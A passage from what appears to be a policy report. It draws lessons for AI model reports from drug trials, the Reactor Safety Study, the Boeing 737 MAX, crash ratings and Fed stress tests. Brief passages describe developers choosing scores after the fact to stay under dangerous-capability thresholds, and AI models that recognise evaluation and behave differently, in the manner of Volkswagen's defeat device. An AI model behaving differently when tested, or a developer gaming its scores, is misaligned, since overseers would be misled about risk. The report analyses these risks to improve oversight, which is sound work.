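Since April 2025 the policy has also covered new uses of existing drugs, applications that companies withdraw and those on which the committee gives a negative opinion (Kirkegaard, 2025). The EMA's proposal for this wider scope excluded generics and close copies of biological drugs (Quigley, 2024, *Revised Scope and updated Toolkit*). The EMA used to have 60 days from the European Commission's decision on a drug to publish. It now has 120 days from the committee's opinion, according to Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data for medicinal products*.

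### What carries over to AI reports

Of these practices, trial registration would be the easiest for AI developers to copy. Before testing a model, a developer would publish a list of planned tests, with the main score and indicative threshold for each, and a hash in place of anything secret. Readers could then compare the list with the system card and ask about any test missing from the card.

A developer that wants to launch a model would prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability test, whereas a drug company wants its trial to show a strong effect. If the invented company's threshold were 70%, it could stay below it by deciding after the test that its main score was the one for a single attempt (62%) and not the one for five (74%). Registering the main score in advance would prevent that, but cheating would be easier than in medicine. The newer antidepressant trials had a median of about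 440 patients, so hundreds of people knew about a typical one, while a developer can run a benchmark privately in an afternoon and register it the next morning.

AI developers can also adopt the FDA's practice of keeping reviews separate. Massie's superiors overruled him, but his objection stayed in the record under his name, apart from the memos of the officials who approved the drug. The 1983 distinction between assessing a risk and managing it supports a similar separation. A developer could publish its testers' findings, its safety committee's recommendation and the final decision as three short documents signed by different people. Unlike FDA reviewers, the testers would still work for the company selling the product, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than their dissent.

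Publishing the reasons for a refusal would have helped readers understand the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved without saying which safety standard it had missed. But the FDA's letters refusing approval are valuable partly because the regulator writes them and the company can't edit them, whereas a developer that withholds its own model writes the only account of that decision.

That difference exists because frontier AI has no approving authority, which is the hardest part of the medicines system to copy. The FDA gets complete protocols and raw data because it can keep a drug off the market. Nobody has to approve a frontier model before its launch, so the American state laws on AI reports rely on fines, as the rules for ClinicalTrials.gov do. Compliance with the state laws may turn out to be similar to compliance with those rules unless someone checks it publicly.

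Models also change much faster than drugs. Vilazodone is still the same compound that patients took in its trials, so a trial from 2009 can inform a prescription today. A developer may retrain a model several times before anyone could finish a trial of how much the model helps novices.

The third obstacle is that AI developers have no agreed endpoints. Psychiatrists have standard scales for depression, which let the FDA compare one antidepressant with another, but each AI company picks its own tests. Most of these tests are surrogate endpoints. OpenAI uses biology quizzes as a surrogate for weapon-making, much as the FDA used amyloid as a surrogate for memory. The FDA had to argue in writing that its surrogate was reasonably likely to predict the real outcome, and developers could do the same for each test they rely on.

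Accelerated approval also requires a follow-up study, and a developer ought to promise one when it classifies a model as a precaution. The FDA's experience suggests that a promise isn't enough. In 2021 it approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, over the objections of some of its own experts, and required a safety study of 300 patients. KFF Health News found that the study had enrolled 21 by the autumn of 2025, while the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably caused by the drug. Hundreds of other required studies were behind schedule. A government spokesperson replied, correctly, that studies can run late for legitimate reasons, but patients kept taking the drug in the meantime.

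## Disclosure of test results for reactors, aircraft, cars and banks

A drug company runs its own trials, and a regulator decides whether it may sell the drug. Reactors, aircraft, cars and banks each have a different division of this work.

| Case | Who tests or analyses | What the public sees | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors, 1975 | A team working for the regulator under an outside director | The whole study and a short summary | The regulator, which licenses each plant |
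| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, whose employees also do much of the checking on the regulator's behalf | The certificate and the pilot training requirements, but not the safety assessment | The regulator |
| US cars | The maker, for the legal minimum; the government and an insurers' institute, for ratings | The ratings | The maker, though the regulator can order a recall |
| Large US banks | The central bank | Each bank's results and the conditions of the test | The central bank, which sets how much capital each bank must hold |

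### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957, a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), opponents of nuclear power liked to cite the figure, and refuting it became a priority for the commission. In 1972 the commission brought in Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate how likely such accidents were. Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's technical advisers, wondered whether it should dare to try "till we really know how".

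Rasmussen's team couldn't measure the chance of a core melt, the accident that would release the most radioactivity, because no commercial reactor of the type it studied had ever had one. It used fault trees and event trees to calculate the chance from the failure rates of parts. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree starts with one failure and works forward to its possible outcomes.

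These calculations depend heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million attempts. If 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a fire, both fail about once in 20,000 attempts, or 50 times as often.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in January 1975, published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) that October. A table in the Executive Summary put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, against 1 in 2 million for lightning. The charts showed other kinds of accident as about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people, but they counted only people who would die soon after an accident. The text covered later cancers separately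 and described the increase in cancers as hard to detect.

The summary states that the study "made no judgment on the acceptability of nuclear risks". But a reader who has just seen reactors compared favourably with lightning, dam failures and hurricanes will probably make that judgement anyway. The NRC encouraged this with a press release in which its chairman called the risk very low compared with other risks.

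Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings over the study, particularly its summary. In 1977 the NRC asked seven experts under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California at Santa Barbara, to review it. Some had criticised the study, some had defended it, and others were new to the dispute.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method of Rasmussen's study sound and the effort honest. They couldn't tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. Its charts allowed for an error of a factor of five either way, so an accident with a stated chance of one in a million might have a chance of anywhere from one in 5 million to one in 200,000. The group was certain that this understated the uncertainty, but couldn't work out by how much. It found that Rasmussen's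 team had too little data, had dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, and had used some statistical methods that were wrong.

Frank von Hippel, one of the seven, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown. The group printed his dissent in a one-sentence footnote with his initials.

Lewis and colleagues were especially critical of the Executive Summary, by far the most widely read part of the study among the public and policymakers. They called it "a poor description of the contents of the report" because it did not convey the full consequences of accidents or the uncertainty of the estimates. They also found that people had misused the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable. Even expert reviewers struggled to trace the main report's calculations, so few readers could have checked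 the summary against it. According to a note in the policy statement that the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, Lewis told the NRC that the Executive Summary was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and not a summary at all.

In that statement, dated 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary". It also no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send the Lewis review to everyone known to have received the study, attach the review to all future copies, and find out which licensing decisions had relied on the study's numbers. By comparison, a developer that corrects a system card in a change log reaches only the readers who return to the card.

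Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant that its operators misunderstood. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not take enough account of these findings. Wellock writes that the study later regained its credibility because it had identified key weaknesses behind the accident. The NRC had promoted the study's least reliable number, its reassuring estimate of total risk, and had made too little use of its ranking of weak points. A developer could make the same mistake by opening its system card with an overall risk rating and leaving the specific failures testers found for a later chapter.

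### The Boeing 737 MAX

The NRC had at least published the whole study, so outsiders could find its faults. An aircraft maker normally shares its safety assessment only with the regulator, and in the case of the 737 MAX, the regulator didn't know enough either.

Boeing does most of the testing of its new airliners, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to certify them. The FAA delegates much of the checking to Boeing employees, who act on its behalf while Boeing pays them. It does this because it has too few engineers to check everything itself and Boeing's staff know the aircraft best.

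The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In the original design, MCAS could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at high speed. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly.

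Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". It based this rating on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but without the false warnings that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading repeatedly triggered the automatic flight-control software MCAS on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flying from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019 killed another 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX.

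In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the assumption about pilots. A month later, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA could not judge MCAS independently because Boeing had not presented it as one complete function. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf. In September 2020, the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee reported that Boeing had not given the FAA the result of a 2012 simulator test, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and considered the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds.

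In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual. The FAA officials responsible for training agreed, without knowing that the software now also worked at low speeds. Most pilots first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator sessions. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials who set the training. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022.

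The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event, and the FAA required simulator training. The FAA also published its review of the new design and invited comments, so the public learned far more about the repaired aircraft than it had about the original. A law passed that December requires makers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilot.

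Like the FAA, outside evaluators of AI models can question only the changes they know about. The 2012 simulator result is a more troubling precedent, because no reader of Boeing's documents could have known it was missing.

### Crash tests and star ratings

In the US, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no official approves a new car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later tests some models and can order a recall if one fails. Buyers therefore learn only that every new car is supposed to meet the same minimum standards.

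Published ratings let buyers compare cars above that minimum. In 1979 NHTSA began releasing results from frontal crashes into a wall at 35 miles per hour, when the legal standard used 30. These crashes had about 36% more energy, because crash energy rises with the square of the speed. In the 1990s NHTSA began using the forces on crash-test dummies to estimate the chance of serious injury, and awarding stars based on that estimate. On its original frontal scale, five stars meant a chance of 10% or less, and four stars meant 11% to 20%. The scale was public and the same for every maker, so no maker could change the thresholds after seeing its score.

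NHTSA usually buys its test cars from dealers, which makes it hard for a carmaker to supply a specially prepared one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, does the same for its own ratings.

Carmakers can keep selling a car after a bad rating, as Fiat could when Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, gave its ageing Punto zero stars in 2017. Ratings work because buyers and journalists notice them and makers don't want to come last. Volvo's S40 earned four stars within months of Euro NCAP's first published results in 1997, when carmakers had complained that no car could.

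Carmakers also design to the test. In 2012 the insurers' institute introduced a crash test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Three of the first eleven models earned one of the top two ratings, and carmakers soon strengthened their cars. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating. Some carmakers had reinforced only the side that the institute tested. The institute began rating the passenger's side the next year.

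Volkswagen went much further in emissions tests, by installing software that recognised the test and turned up the pollution controls. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that some of the company's diesel cars emitted nitrogen oxides on the road at up to 40 times the permitted level. An AI model that picks up signs that it is being evaluated might behave differently even if nobody programmed it to, so a common test for AI would have to deal with this from the start.

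A common test also has to change as products improve. Once most cars were earning four or five stars, NHTSA made its ratings stricter for 2011 models, so buyers could no longer compare them directly with ratings for earlier models.

For AI, public ratings would suit safeguards better than dangerous capabilities. Nearly everyone wants a model that is hard to misuse, so developers could compete for the best score, as carmakers do with safety ratings. A public ranking of models by hacking ability would also help attackers choose which one to use.

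### Bank stress tests

The US Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, publishes each large bank's stress test results separately from the requirement it sets for that bank. For the test, it invents a severe recession and estimates how much each bank would lose. Losses use up a bank's capital, the part of its funding that it doesn't owe to anyone. The main measure is the ratio of capital to the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

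The first bank stress test took place in 2009, when investors no longer believed what banks told them about their mortgage losses. Barr (2025), now a Fed governor, was at the Treasury then and recalls the test in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. Regulators tested 19 institutions, published the results for each, and told ten of them to raise $75 billion in total. Nine of the ten raised private capital within six months. Confidence recovered despite the shortfalls, probably because investors had assumed something worse. The government had also promised to supply capital if nobody else would. Barr thinks this promise played a big role, and an AI developer that publishes a bad result has no similar support.

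In June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) published stress test results for 32 banks. In the hypothetical recession it used, unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by 30%, and the banks lose nearly $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio falls from 12.8% to 11.2%, against a legal minimum of 4.5%. The Fed also published each bank's results and compared the scenario with the previous year's. The economy shrinks by 4.6% in the 2026 scenario and by 7.8% in the 2025 one, but share prices fall further in the 2026 scenario.

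The fall to 11.2% is a result, although it comes from a model of the economy, not from observing banks in a real recession. The Federal Reserve (2026) made a determination when it concluded in its press release that large banks are "well positioned to weather a severe recession". The decision is how much capital each bank must hold. In 2025 the Fed published the results in June and announced the requirements on 29 August, to take effect on 1 October, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed releases individual capital requirements for large banks* (2025).

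Since 2020, a formula has linked a bank's stress test result to its capital requirement. The bank's stress capital buffer is the projected fall in its capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends. If the ratio would fall from 12% to 9.5%, and the dividends come to 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, the buffer is 3 percentage points. Adding this to the 4.5% minimum gives a requirement of 7.5%, before any surcharge for the very largest banks. Under the earlier system, the Fed could also object to a bank's plans because the bank managed its risks badly. Barr thinks the formula made the requirements more predictable but left the Fed less room to consider each bank's unusual features.

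#### Publishing the test in advance

Because the results now determine how much capital banks must hold, banks wanted to know exactly how the Fed calculated them. In December 2024 their trade associations sued the Fed for keeping parts of the test secret. In 2025 the Fed proposed to average each bank's results over two years and to take public comments on its models and scenarios.

Governor Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, supported the changes because he expected them to increase confidence that the process was fair and to bring in criticism that would improve the models. Barr, also a governor, compared the changes to handing out the questions before an exam. He says that in the late 2010s some banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts cut some banks'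 projected losses by billions of dollars, but they would have become too expensive to renew as a real recession approached. Barr also expects banks to complain about model errors that raise their requirements but not about errors that lower them, so each round of comments could make the test easier.

The Federal Reserve (2026) voted in February to leave the existing requirements in place until 2027 while it considered the comments. The results published that June therefore did not change how much capital any bank had to hold. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented because the Fed would normally have set new requirements from the 2026 results, which reflected the banks' most recent risks.

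The Fed's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Each year the public will be able to comment on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. The averaging starts in 2028 so that it includes only results from models that have been through public comment. The Fed expects the changes to reduce year-to-year swings in the requirements by about 50% without materially changing their total, according to *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, from the Brazilian outlet TNOnline.

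Averaging alone could account for a reduction of that size. Let *x*ₜ be a bank's result in year *t*. With averaging, the change from one year to the next is

(*x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₋₁)/2 − (*x*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ₋₂)/2 = (*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₂)/2.

If the results vary independently around a steady level, results two years apart typically differ by as much as results one year apart, so the formula halves the swings. The drawback is that a bank whose position suddenly worsens faces only half of the increase in the first year.

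Barr cast the only vote against the rules and warned that they would significantly weaken the test. Another critic, Christopher Appel of the think tank Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge the banks' assumptions (reported by 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). In 2025, Barr had proposed a similar separation of the tests from capital requirements, to make the tests as informative as possible.

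Barr's worry about gaming is well founded, but the banks' complaint was also fair, because companies should be able to challenge a rule that costs them money. A regulator that tied AI developers' duties to a test score would face the same conflict. It could publish the scoring rules and keep the questions secret, but developers would still learn a lot about the test from their scores.

### What an AI developer could adopt

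A developer could copy many of these practices tomorrow, but some work only if another organisation runs the test or can demand information.

| Practice | Case | What a developer could do alone | What needs a regulator or a common test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the summary within the evidence | Reactors | Let the people who did the analysis veto the summary | Nothing |
| Correcting a published report | Reactors | Send corrections to known recipients and attach them to old copies | Forcing a correction that the developer resists |
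| Reassessing after a change | Aircraft | Recheck its determinations and tell evaluators and customers what changed | Inspecting the records for changes that nobody mentioned |
| Disclosing unwelcome internal tests | Aircraft | Publish them, or give them to evaluators | Penalties for hiding them |
| Testing the product on sale | Cars | Confirm which version it tested | Testers who obtain the model as ordinary customers do |
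| Scoring everyone on one scale | Cars | Report its score on an existing public test | A body that tests every developer under the same conditions and updates the test |
| Publishing results apart from decisions | Banks | Issue two documents | Making all developers do so on the same schedule |
| Attaching a consequence to a score | Banks | Promise one in its safety framework | Setting the consequence independently and enforcing it |
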